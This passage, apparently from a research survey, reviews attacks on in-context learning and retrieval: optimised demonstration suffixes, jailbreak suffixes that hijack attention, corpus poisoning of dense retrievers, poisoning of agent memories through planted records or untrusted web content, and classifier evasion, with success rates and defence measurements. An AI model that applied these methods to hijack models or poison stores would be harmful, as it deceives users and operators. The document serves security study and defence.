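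Among keys, attention sinks are the closest thing to natural hubs. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* counts how often the first token is among the N tokens that receive the most attention, and finds that it frequently is. This count is in effect a k-occurrence for a single key. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink keys are outliers, with a cosine similarity of about zero to the average key. An ordinary hub lies near the centre of the data because the queries and items are mixed together. In an attention head, the queries and keys are separated, and a sink lies closer to the queries than to the other keys.

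A test on models that process both images and text shows that the direction of a key can make a token capture attention. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), researchers gave eight random image tokens the key of the text's attention sink. These tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length. Removing the sink's direction from the natural image sinks reduced their share to zero.

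An experiment on a graph transformer suggests that dot products encourage sinks. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) studied GRIT, which reads molecules as graphs and scores pairs of atoms with a formula more complex than a dot product. Replacing that formula with a dot product raised the rate of sinks from 0.09 to 0.68 on the same molecules. This supports the premise that, at least in attention, some failures come from the scoring formula.

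These results don't show that an attacker could write a demonstration with such a key. The image experiment changed the vectors directly, but an attacker can change only the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that sink keys are nearly identical in every prompt and often occupy only one or two dimensions, separate from the keys of other tokens. Ordinary words may be unable to produce a key in that region.

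Demonstrations also have limited scope to capture attention through unusually long keys. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) compares the squared length of the longest key in a head with the average squared length. The ratio was 5 or less in 99.8% of 5,888 heads from 16 models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the longest key in those heads was at most √5, or about 2.2, times the typical length. These figures come from trained models processing text that nobody had optimised to produce a long key.

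### Short suffixes on every demonstration

*Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of optimised text inside demonstrations. In its threat model, the attacker publishes the language model with a hidden set of demonstrations and has full access to the model, including the gradients that show how each change in the text would affect the output. The attacker adds a few tokens to the end of each demonstration's text and leaves the labels, the instruction and the user's input unchanged.

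On film reviews, Zhou and colleagues aimed to make the model always answer "positive". They optimised the suffixes on only two reviews and tested them on 1,000. The attack succeeds when the model calls a negative review positive, so the table gives the model's accuracy on negative reviews in the SST-2 data set before and after the attack.

| Model | Two examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
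|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 87.8% → 0.0% | 93.8% → 2.0% | 93.0% → 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 81.2% → 42.2% | 81.4% → 19.0% | 82.6% → 0.8% |
| LLaMA-13b | 76.4% → 37.8% | 88.0% → 13.4% | 90.0% → 0.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 86.0% → 73.4% | 91.6% → 8.2% | 81.0% → 0.0% |

The attack worked almost perfectly on all four models with eight examples, but LLaMA3.1-8b still classified most negative reviews correctly when there were only two. Access to gradients was important for attacking this newer model. Two searches that didn't use gradients left its accuracy at 84.8% and 68.4% with eight examples.

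More examples seemed to make the model easier to attack in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who altered every example. Each additional one therefore gave the attacker more text to control and added no clean text to the prompt. A single planted example, by contrast, needs an advantage above ln n over n clean ones, so the advantage it needs grows with n.

More demonstrations also failed to strengthen the attack on a harder task, which was to make LLaMA-7b label every news article "tech". With four demonstrations, the model labeled 20.0% of sports articles and none of the world news correctly. With eight, it got 56.0% of sports articles and 29.6% of world news right. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more demonstrations make models easier to hijack.

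The suffixes kept working when Zhou and colleagues attached them to different demonstrations, and those learned on one set of film reviews worked on another. This is what a hub would do, since it doesn't depend on a particular input. But a better match alone can't explain the result. Suppose every suffix raised the score of its demonstration by the same amount, Δ. The label share of "positive" would then be

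share = e^Δ · Σ exp(sᵢ) over positive examples / (e^Δ · Σ exp(sᵢ) over all examples)

and the factor e^Δ cancels. To change the answer, the suffixes have to favour the positive examples over the negative ones, change the label information that the model takes from the examples, or affect the output in some other way. Zhou and colleagues optimised for the final answer, so any of these could have happened.

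They suggest that the suffixes draw attention away from the user's input. Their evidence is an attention map from LLaMA-7b for one review, in which two suffix tokens received the largest weights. One map is weak evidence, especially because Jiao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the attention a demonstration receives and its influence on the output.

### Small edits and the single-example case

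An earlier attack, advICL, needs less access to the model. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed characters and swapped words in the demonstrations, using only the model's scores for possible next tokens. They used a sentence encoder to limit how far each edited example could move from its original meaning. The attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong label to an input it had previously classified correctly.

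On DBpedia, a task with 14 topics, this attack succeeded on LLaMA-7B for 59.4% of inputs with one example, 91.3% with four and 97.7% with eight. On SST-2 the figures were 41.9%, 44.0% and 56.4%. As in the suffix attack, the attacker could edit every example, so prompts with more examples had more places to make changes.

The result with one example counts against the label-share model. The label of a lone demonstration has a share of 1 whatever its score, so editing the text can't change its share. Yet the edits changed more than half of the correct answers on DBpedia. With clean text, the model classified 71.0% of inputs correctly from a single example, so it was clearly using the instruction and its own knowledge. The edits must have disrupted something other than the competition between demonstrations.

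Wang and colleagues also tested whether edits made for one input would mislead the model on others. With eight examples on DBpedia, these edits lowered average accuracy on new inputs by 33% in relative terms. Edits tuned on 15 inputs lowered it by 72%, from 78.6% to 21.7%. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the tuned edits lowered accuracy by only 10%, although edits made for one input at a time had succeeded in every case.

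An attack can therefore be almost perfect on the input it was made for and nearly useless on others. Only edits that generalise could be hubs. The suffixes of Zhou and colleagues generalised much better, but their attacker had access to gradients and could add new tokens without preserving the original meaning.

Attacks based on typing errors may also be out of date. Zhou and colleagues tested one modelled on advICL, which swapped characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. With eight examples on SST-2, LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on negative reviews was 85.8% under this attack, no worse than with clean text.

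### Suffixes that dominate the final tokens

The closest test of the affinity prediction comes from jailbreaking. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) asked why some optimised suffixes make a model comply with many harmful instructions while others work on only a few. They used an existing automated search to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised on one instruction, and tested them on 741 instructions. A separate classifier graded the responses for harmfulness. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest succeeded on 20% to 60%.

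Ben-Tov and colleagues first located the part of the model's computation that the suffixes depend on. In chat models, a few fixed template tokens sit between the user's message and the response. When they blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all of the 1,000 previously successful attacks they sampled failed. Blocking other parts of the prompt or the response from attending to the suffix had much less effect.

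They then paired successful and failed attempts at the same instruction, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made most of the failed attempts succeed. These two interventions give causal evidence, which the attention map for the demonstration attack does not.

To measure how strongly a piece of text affects the last template token, they defined a dominance score. Let **y** be the total output of a layer's attention heads at that token, and let **y**_T be the part that comes from a set of tokens T, such as the suffix. Then

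dominance(T) = (**y**_T · **y**) / ‖**y**‖²

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix then has a dominance score of 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest has 0.25. The score depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so a token that attracts attention but contributes little has a low score.

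On 30 harmful instructions, the optimised suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as those of other text in the same position, including random characters, historical facts, formatting requests and handwritten jailbreaks. The suffix's position just before the template tokens can't explain the difference, because the comparison texts were in the same place. In the successful attacks, the harmful instruction contributed very little in the later layers.

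For each of 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues then compared the average dominance score over the harmful instructions with the share of instructions on which the suffix worked. The rank correlation in layer 20 was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. Squared, this means dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in rank. Layer 20 was among the four layers with the strongest correlation, but the result was similar on instructions that the researchers had not used to compare layers.

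The relationship also held among attempts that the model had refused, so strong dominance is more than a side effect of the model starting to comply. A version of the measure that used only the highest attention scores, without the value vectors, gave similar results. This result is the most direct evidence on how queries match keys.

### Whether a widely effective suffix is a hub

A widely effective suffix and an adversarial hub both work on many inputs that their maker never saw, at least partly by getting high similarity scores. Both also displace the content that should have determined the result, which is the user's instruction for the suffix and the right picture for the hub.

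Hubs and suffixes can obtain those scores in different ways. A hub in a search system has to move towards fixed queries. The template tokens come after the suffix, so by the middle layers their query vectors already contain information from it. A suffix could therefore get high scores by moving its own keys towards the queries, by moving the queries towards its keys, or both. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. If the change in the queries accounts for most of the effect, the suffix is exploiting an influence over queries that items in two-tower recommenders lack.

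A suffix also has several tokens whose attention weights add up, so part of its dominance could come from having many moderately good keys, which is closer to the volume route. The moderate correlation also leaves most of the variation in how widely suffixes work unexplained.

The largest gap in the evidence is that these suffixes were appended to instructions, not demonstrations. An instruction has no competing labels, and the attacker wants the model to ignore it. A planted demonstration has to attract more attention than the clean ones and pass on its label. The evidence makes it plausible that optimised text can dominate attention for many inputs, but it doesn't establish that one demonstration can do so against several clean ones. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested that case.

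No published study appears to have measured k-occurrences among the keys of demonstrations either. Researchers could do this by fixing a set of demonstrations, running many inputs, and counting how often each label's key ranks first in the heads that Gao and Gao identified as readers. With eight demonstrations, each key would rank first for one input in eight on average, so even a key that ranked first for every input would reach only eight times the average. No key could meet the tenfold threshold that Nielsen and colleagues used, so the test would need more demonstrations or a different threshold.

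They could then alter one demonstration and repeat the count. A hub should rank first for most of the new inputs, but to win each one in the label-share model, it would also need to lead by more than ln n. Measuring the query vectors before and after the change would show whether the demonstration had moved towards the inputs or pulled them towards itself.

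## Poisoned demonstration stores and agent memories

A two-tower retriever can choose what enters a language model's prompt from a store of worked examples, documents, or an agent's records of its past tasks. (An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks.) Attacks on such a store directly test weaknesses of recommender systems, but only in the retrieval step, before the language model reads the results.

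### Retrieval and influence

An attack on a store needs both retrieval and influence, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, write the attacker's goal as the product of the two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(target output, given retrieval)

If the retriever returns a planted example for 90% of requests and the model follows it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 45% of requests (0.9 × 0.5). Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 50%, while a model that followed the example 90% of the time would raise it to 81%. The attacks on demonstrations by Zhou and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues put the altered text straight into the prompt, which is equivalent to a retrieval rate of 100%.

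Text can succeed at being retrieved but fail to influence the language model, or the reverse. A retriever compares texts as single vectors, so a string of unrelated words can rank highly even if it contains no meaningful message. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) created passages of this kind in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. One such passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of test questions on the most vulnerable retriever they tested. When they made it begin with a fixed false message, that share fell to 11.7%.

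A clear message may also never reach the model. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, found that the attacker's plain message never ranked in the top ten for any of about 50 unrelated queries, on any of nine retrievers. A message that does reach the model can still fail. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that models with medical knowledge often correct blatant errors in retrieved reports, so their attack altered points on which a diagnosis is uncertain anyway.

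This conflict is probably weaker for demonstrations than for documents. Many stores index only the input of each example, not its label or solution. An attacker can then tailor the input to the retriever and use the label to steer the model, whereas a document has to do both with one text and one vector.

### A few passages among millions

Zhong and colleagues tested corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds passages to a collection without changing the retriever. They searched for the words that gave a passage the highest average dot product with a set of training questions, much as Zhang, Suya and colleagues moved an image towards the average caption to make a hub. To make several passages, they grouped similar questions and wrote one passage for each group. The attacker needs the retriever's weights and, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025)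 points out, a complete set of training questions.

The table gives the share of new questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. The collection held 2.6 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search queries | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
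| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on the same dataset | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack reached at least half of the questions on all of these retrievers. But the best-known figure, 84.2% of questions reached with one passage, comes from Contriever, an outlier. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found Contriever abnormally vulnerable and warn against treating it as typical. The passages also rarely worked on retrievers other than the one they were made for, reaching fewer than 0.5% of questions on a similar model and none on other families. They had no effect on BM25, an older method that matches words and has no towers.

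Ben-Tov and Sharif made the task harder by requiring every inserted passage to carry the attacker's message and reach the top ten results. Their attack, GASLITE, adds an optimised string after the message. They tested it on a collection of 8.8 million passages, and its success depended mostly on how much the attacker knew about the queries.

| What the attacker knew | Passages planted | Reach |
|---|---|---|
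| The exact query | 1 | First place every time, on all nine retrievers |
| Half of the queries about one topic | 10 | Top ten for most of the other half, on six of nine retrievers |
| A sample of queries on all subjects | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of new queries, on most retrievers |

Segment attacks on recommenders also work better on a narrower audience. Vector length matters here too. Retrievers that score by dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, and the planted passages had unusually long vectors. Among the cosine retrievers, those that gave even random pairs of texts a high similarity were easier targets. These are correlations across nine models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test whether either property causes the weakness.

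One test of GASLITE promoted a product, as an attack on a recommender system might. The test used an invented phone brand and ten planted passages praising it. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never appeared in the top ten results for held-out questions about buying a phone. With GASLITE's strings added, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of those questions. Before the attack, the iPhone had appeared for 77.5%, with about 115,000 passages mentioning it or its maker.

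Both steps, retrieving a planted passage and changing the answer, were tested on a chat application that answered questions about the Harry Potter books. The planted passages were meant to make its answers hostile to the main character. The application retrieved a planted passage for 65% of 20 questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative. If answers changed only when a planted passage was retrieved, the second step worked about 54% of the time. The message without the optimised string was retrieved for one question and changed no answers.

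### Retrieved examples compared with random ones

Retrieval also changes the effect of tampering with a prompt. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-2-7B eight demonstrations on each of six classification datasets. They chose the demonstrations at random or with one of three retrievers (BM25 and two dense retrievers). Their attack success rate is the share of the model's normal accuracy that an attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

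| What the attack altered | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input, with typing errors | 53.6% | 49.6–50.1% |
| Input, with similar words | 55.7% | 51.5–52.4% |
| Input, with words that suit the context | 67.7% | 59.8–63.5% |
| Text of the demonstrations | 24.1% | 27.7–31.5% |
| Labels of the demonstrations | 88.8% | 88.9–91.2% |
| Labels, in a variant called "Fix" | 59.8% | 53.0–56.4% |
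| Half of the store, replaced with irrelevant examples | 4.0% | 4.8–6.4% |

Retrieved demonstrations made the model more robust to altered inputs, by 4.87 percentage points with the best retriever. Yu and colleagues suggest that closely related demonstrations give the model context that makes up for the altered input. But they conclude that retrieval also makes the model rely too heavily on its demonstrations, which leaves it more vulnerable when an attacker alters them.

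The results only partly support that second conclusion. Retrieval increased the damage when the attack edited the text, made almost no difference when it swapped the labels, and reduced the damage in the "Fix" variant. Most of that reduction came from one dataset, TREC, where the loss was between 3% and 10% with retrieved examples and 41% with random ones.

Irrelevant examples did little harm either way. With half of the store replaced, a prompt of eight randomly chosen examples would have contained about four irrelevant ones, yet the model lost only 4% of its accuracy. An attacker therefore gains little by filling a store with unrelated text, even if some of it reaches the prompt. The altered demonstrations in this study were real examples with changed words or labels. Yu and colleagues did not design them to be retrieved, so the results mainly concern the second step.

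### Who can write to an agent's memory

Many agents save a record of each task and retrieve similar records as demonstrations for later ones. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes existing attacks on these memories in the same two stages, retrieval and then in-context hijacking. An attacker without direct access to the memory must first get the agent to save a poisoned record.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can write to the store, knows the retriever's weights and can place a trigger phrase in the victim's request. The attacker chooses a trigger that will move any request containing it to an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the only nearby records are planted ones. A hub instead moves to where the queries already are. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%. Across agents for driving, question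 answering and health records, the retriever returned planted records 82% of the time and the attack succeeded end to end 63% of the time, so about 77% of those retrievals led to a successful attack. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which is closer to the retrieval rate than to the end-to-end rate.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed the need for write access. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. In the medical version, the attacker tries to make the agent answer requests about one patient with another patient's data. The attacker adds text to a normal request that leads the agent to substitute the second patient for the first in its reasoning, then repeats the request with less and less of the added text. Eventually the agent stores a normal-looking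 request with reasoning that still substitutes the second patient. Later requests about the first patient resemble the stored one, so the retriever returns it.

The agent produced the intended record for 98.2% of attack requests, and it followed the attacker's reasoning on 76.8% of later victim requests. Success ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% on a shopping site. The attacker needed only 10 to 15 requests per target, but the memories began with at most four records and other users contributed only 30 to 50 requests, so the attacker made roughly a fifth to a quarter of all requests. AgentPoison, by contrast, needed to poison less than 0.1% of its store.

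Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless requests. On the hospital records where the attack succeeded least, increasing these requests from 25 to 100 cut its success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, partly because the agent stored fewer of the planted records. On the shopping site, the rate fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. The top-k cut-off can explain the difference, because a clean record can displace a planted one only if it ranks among the few the retriever returns. The hospital requests were short and similar across patients, so many harmless records could compete for those places.

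*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls both kinds of access impractical, since even the second attacker needs to use the victim's agent. Recent work instead studies attackers who control only a web page, email or file that the agent reads. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on two agent systems, HERMES and OpenClaw, with 3,240 cases. They list four ways outside content gets into memory: the content tells the agent to save something, the agent judges the content worth saving under its standing instructions, the agent summarises a long session, or the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

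| Attack | Who can write | First stage | Target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Someone with access to the store | 82% retrieved | 63% of triggered requests |
| Dong and colleagues | Any user of a shared memory | 98.2% of attack requests stored | 76.8% of victim requests |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | Author of content the agent reads | 66.7% written to memory | 64.7% of those written |
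| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Author of content the agent reads | 34.3% written to memory | 17.4% of those written |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. HERMES saves more freely, and it loads its saved memory into every new session, so a planted record needs no retrieval. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. In OpenClaw, outside text that directly ordered the model to remember something got into memory 18% of the time and changed later behaviour in 44% of those cases. An order that took effect only after the user gave a common reply got into memory 68% of the time but changed later behaviour in only 14% of those cases. The two attacks had similar overall success rates, at 8% and 9%.

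Memories that summarise or filter what they keep make the first stage harder. According to *MemPoison* (2026), earlier attacks fail against such memories because a planted record has to survive the selection and still be retrievable afterwards. *MemIncept* describes another trade-off, in which records that look harmless tend to have little effect on behaviour. Its solution is to plant several harmless-looking records that change behaviour together. This makes retrieval harder. If an attack needs two records and the retriever returns each 90% of the time, independently, it returns both only 81% of the time.

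*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by planting one piece of text in a single tool result and following the agent through later tasks. All five were susceptible, to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to the memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. *MemoryDojo* also tracked how planted text spreads. An agent that retrieves a planted record and acts on it may save that action as a new record, so the store can end up with more copies than the attacker planted. A recommender has a similar loop when it trains on clicks that its own recommendations produced.

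### What a single success rate hides

Almost every study here defines "attack success rate" differently. Yu and colleagues use it for lost accuracy and do not require a particular wrong answer. Dash and colleagues use it for the share of cases in which the agent saved the planted instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Their "retrieval success rate" requires a change in behaviour, while MemoryDojo's measure of the same name counts a planted record that the memory returned even if the agent ignored it.

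An attack is also more likely to work at least once if it has more opportunities. Yang and colleagues report both the share of later tasks on which the attack worked and the share of runs in which it worked at least once. If an attack had a 10% chance of working on each of ten independent tasks, it would work at least once in about 65% of runs.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) shows that an attack can fail on some questions under a defence but newly succeed on others, which the usual measure of defences hides. The study saved four answers to each of 100 questions, with and without planted passages and with and without a defence. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's chosen phrase. With about one planted passage per question and no defence, 60 answers contained it. A filtering defence called TrustRAG removed the phrase from 20 of those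 answers. That alone would be a one-third reduction, but the phrase appeared in 20 other answers that had not contained it before, so the total was still 60.

Matching a phrase is also a poor test of whether the model believed the attacker, because a defended answer may mention the false claim in order to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new failures. A second language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim, and it counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. The defence therefore looks useless when the saved answers are scored by phrase matching, but strong when the same answers are scored by the judge. The judge agreed with human readers on only 64 of 95 answers, and most of the disagreements were over cases it had marked as uncertain.

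Even the starting figure of 60 overstates the attack, because the phrase appeared in 17 answers when no passages had been planted, and only 46 of the 60 were new. The amount of planted text can also change how well a defence appears to work. Two detectors that look for unusual retrieval scores caught 59 of the 60 answers when fewer passages were planted, but none of 96 when the attacker planted five per question. The extra passages were hardly needed to mislead the model, since a single planted passage was enough to reproduce the attacker's phrase in 57 of the 60 cases and all 96 of the others. These results come from small samples and adapted versions of the defences, so they are more useful for deciding how to measure defences than for choosing the best one.

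### Where recommender security applies directly

Corpus poisoning and item promotion are the same operation on the same kind of model. In both, the attacker adds content so that a chosen item ranks highly for chosen requests. Findings on narrow audiences, vector length and differences between encoders therefore apply directly to a demonstration retriever, although GASLITE and Zhong et al. measured these effects on passages rather than labelled examples.

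Findings about fake profiles carry over less well, because planting a record does not change the retriever's weights. They would become relevant if an operator retrained the retriever on records of which stored examples had been used or had helped. Research on two-tower security also does not apply to a store searched with BM25, or to a memory like that of HERMES, which is loaded into every session without a search.

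For stores that use a two-tower retriever, recommender security covers the probability that planted text is retrieved, but not the probability that it then changes the answer. The first probability limits the attack's success rate, because text that isn't retrieved can't affect the answer. If a defence cut the retrieval of AgentPoison's records from 82% to 10%, the attack could succeed on at most 10% of triggered requests, however persuasive the records were.

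## Steering that two-tower retrieval does not predict

A recommender only ranks its items, but a language model also responds to the content of its demonstrations and the meaning of the label words. An attacker can therefore sometimes change the model's answer without having the highest-scoring vector in any comparison.

### Instructions inside a demonstration

Suppose one of 64 film reviews in a prompt contains an instruction to call every later review "positive". This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts commands into text that the language model should treat only as data. The attack succeeds whenever the language model follows the instruction, so adding clean examples helps only if they make it less likely to do so. The label-share model predicts no effect, because with equal scores the review has a label share of only 1/64, and its own label may even be "negative".

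Attention still has to carry the command to the end of the prompt, so query-key scores have some influence. But the command doesn't have to resemble the input, and it doesn't compete with the other labels. Researchers could test this by hiding the same command in a demonstration similar to the input and, separately, in an unrelated one. If query-key matching controls the effect, the command should work much better in the similar demonstration.

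Jiao and colleagues made the closest measurement, using a single corrupted demonstration that contained a wrong rule but no command. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations and found that the models represented both rules by the early-to-middle layers but showed a preference between them only in the late layers. In one test, corruption lowered the correct rule's probability in a late layer from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong rule's from 0 to 0.22. A single minority demonstration thus gave the wrong rule more than a third of the two rules' combined probability.

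### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

Pan and colleagues (2023) divided in-context learning into task recognition, or working out which answers are possible, and task learning, or working out which inputs go with which answers. Similarity matching can explain only task learning. Yang and colleagues traced recognition and learning to separate heads. Recognition heads move the model's final state towards the space that the label words' vectors span, and learning heads turn it towards one label within that space.

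Min and colleagues (2022) gave models demonstrations with randomly assigned labels and found that accuracy barely fell. Under pure matching, accuracy with two classes should be close to 50%, because the best-matching example has the right label only half the time. Task recognition explains the result easily, because random labels leave the list of possible answers intact and the model has already learned what "positive" means.

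Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, replicated this result and then tried labels that shorten the list. Six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Two-tower matching also predicts this collapse, since "dog" has a label share of zero. But when seven of the eight labels were "cat", Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right. If all eight demonstrations score equally, the single "dog" label has a share of only 0.125, yet it seems to have kept "dog" available as an answer.

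The model understands the input in these cases. When Liu decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer led almost every time in layers 9 to 11, but the later layers overrode it.

### Swapping the labels and keeping the keys

A thought experiment separates the two accounts. Take a prompt with two classes, hold every query and key fixed, and exchange the two labels throughout. In the label-share model, each demonstration keeps its weight but now passes on the opposite label, so every answer reverses. A classifier that was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time. Under pure task recognition it stays at 90%. If accuracy is *a* before the swap and *b* after it, the degree of reversal is

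reversal = (a − b) / (2a − 1)

which is 1 for pure matching and 0 for pure recognition.

A real label swap also changes the keys, because a label token contributes to its own key. In the eight sharpest reader heads of Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that the new values moved the answer by 2.16 nats towards the other label, and the new keys moved it by 0.56 nats the opposite way. With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", the swap reversed the model's preference, as matching predicts.

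Real label words give a different result. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) swapped the labels in prompts containing eight demonstrations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the five two-label tasks. The reversal is calculated from the accuracies.

| Task | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, swapped labels | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 0.52 |
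| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 0.53 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 64.6% | 44.7% | 0.68 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.8% | 53.7% | 0.39 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 78.4% | 71.6% | 0.12 |

The MRPC and ETHOS figures are rough, since the model was not far above chance to begin with. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of label words in models of this size. An attacker could still do damage, since swapped labels reduced a good sentiment classifier to guessing, even though they didn't give the attacker control of its answers. The loss grew with the number of examples, from 5–10 points with one to more than 40 with eight.

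Wei and colleagues (2023) found that size makes the difference: large models followed swapped labels, while small ones kept answering by the meaning of the words. Gao and Gao reproduced the trend within one family, Qwen3. Let N be the model's preference for the label that the demonstrations support when the labels are ordinary, and F the same preference when they are swapped. Then

R = (N + F) / 2 and P = (N − F) / 2

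where R is the part that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows word meaning. Pure matching would make P zero, and pure recognition would make R zero. The figures are in nats.

| Parameters | N, ordinary labels | F, swapped labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
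| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The smallest model gives roughly even odds on swapped labels, while the largest favors them by nearly three to one. Yet R/N rises only from 0.49 to 0.58, so even the largest model is roughly midway between matching and recognition. The same kinds of heads appear at every size, but larger models have stronger reader heads and more heads that suppress the influence of word meaning. Instruction tuning the 4-billion-parameter model multiplied both R and P by about 2.5, so their ratio barely changed.

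The evidence for larger current models is less direct. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models on images that conflict with what the models had learned in training. Sixteen demonstrations greatly raised the probability of the right answer on those images but barely changed it on ordinary ones. The demonstrations had true labels, so this shows only that demonstrations can outweigh a strong expectation.

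Following swapped labels doesn't require attention heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) included Mamba models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. These models also learned the swapped labels, although models with attention gained more from additional examples.

### Changed titles against fake profiles

In recommenders built from language models, the attacks that recommender security has studied longest can be compared directly with attacks on text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, tried both on RecFormer, which ranks products by their text. The text attack used an automated search to replace words in a product's title with similar ones. The table gives the average share of users whose top 50 included a target product.

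| Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289% | 0.449% | 0.422% |
| Fake profiles, four methods | 0.283–0.299% | 0.402–0.430% | 0.382–0.434% |
| Changed titles | 1.074% | 1.886% | 1.725% |

The fake profiles had almost no effect, and on beauty products all four methods lowered exposure. Changing titles raised exposure about fourfold. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model relying more on text than on purchase records.

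The attackers had different advantages, however. Fake profiles can affect recommendations only through training, whereas the title search could query the trained recommender about 84 to 104 times per product, which a real service might not allow. Without those queries, changing the title had much less effect. Titles that ChatGPT rewrote to be more attractive raised exposure by 4% to 27%, and adding praise words lowered it by about 15% in two categories and left it unchanged in the third.

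RecFormer encodes the user's history and each product's text and compares the encodings by cosine similarity, so the successful attack is a version of the affinity route. The experiment is therefore evidence against predictions based on fake profiles but not against those based on vector geometry. An older finding was that fake ratings push unpopular items most easily in matrix factorisation, but in this experiment popular products gained more from changed titles.

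The three other recommenders in the study put the user and the product into a single prompt and have no separate towers. Titles changed to attack one recommender also worked on another between TALLRec and CoLLM, which share the language model LLaMA. Titles optimised for CoLLM raised TALLRec's predicted chance that a user would like a beauty product from 15.9% to 21.1%, while titles optimised for RecFormer lowered it to 14.9%. Adversarial demonstrations prepared on a substitute model may likewise fail to transfer to a target built on a different language model.

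### Clean demonstrations and an altered input

*ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers whose demonstrations are all genuine. The attacker writes only the text to be classified, such as a toxic comment, and cannot inspect the model or test attacks on it. A false-claim attack adds a statement that the text is harmless. A template attack imitates the prompt's layout so that the model mistakes the harmful text for another finished demonstration and instead labels an innocent text placed after it. The third attack buries the harmful text in a large amount of harmless material.

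The attack success rate here is the percentage-point drop in the share of target texts that the classifier detects. In the sentiment task, the targets are negative reviews.

| Task | False claim, Llama-3.1-8B | False claim, DeepSeek V3.1 | Template, Llama-3.1-8B | Template, DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
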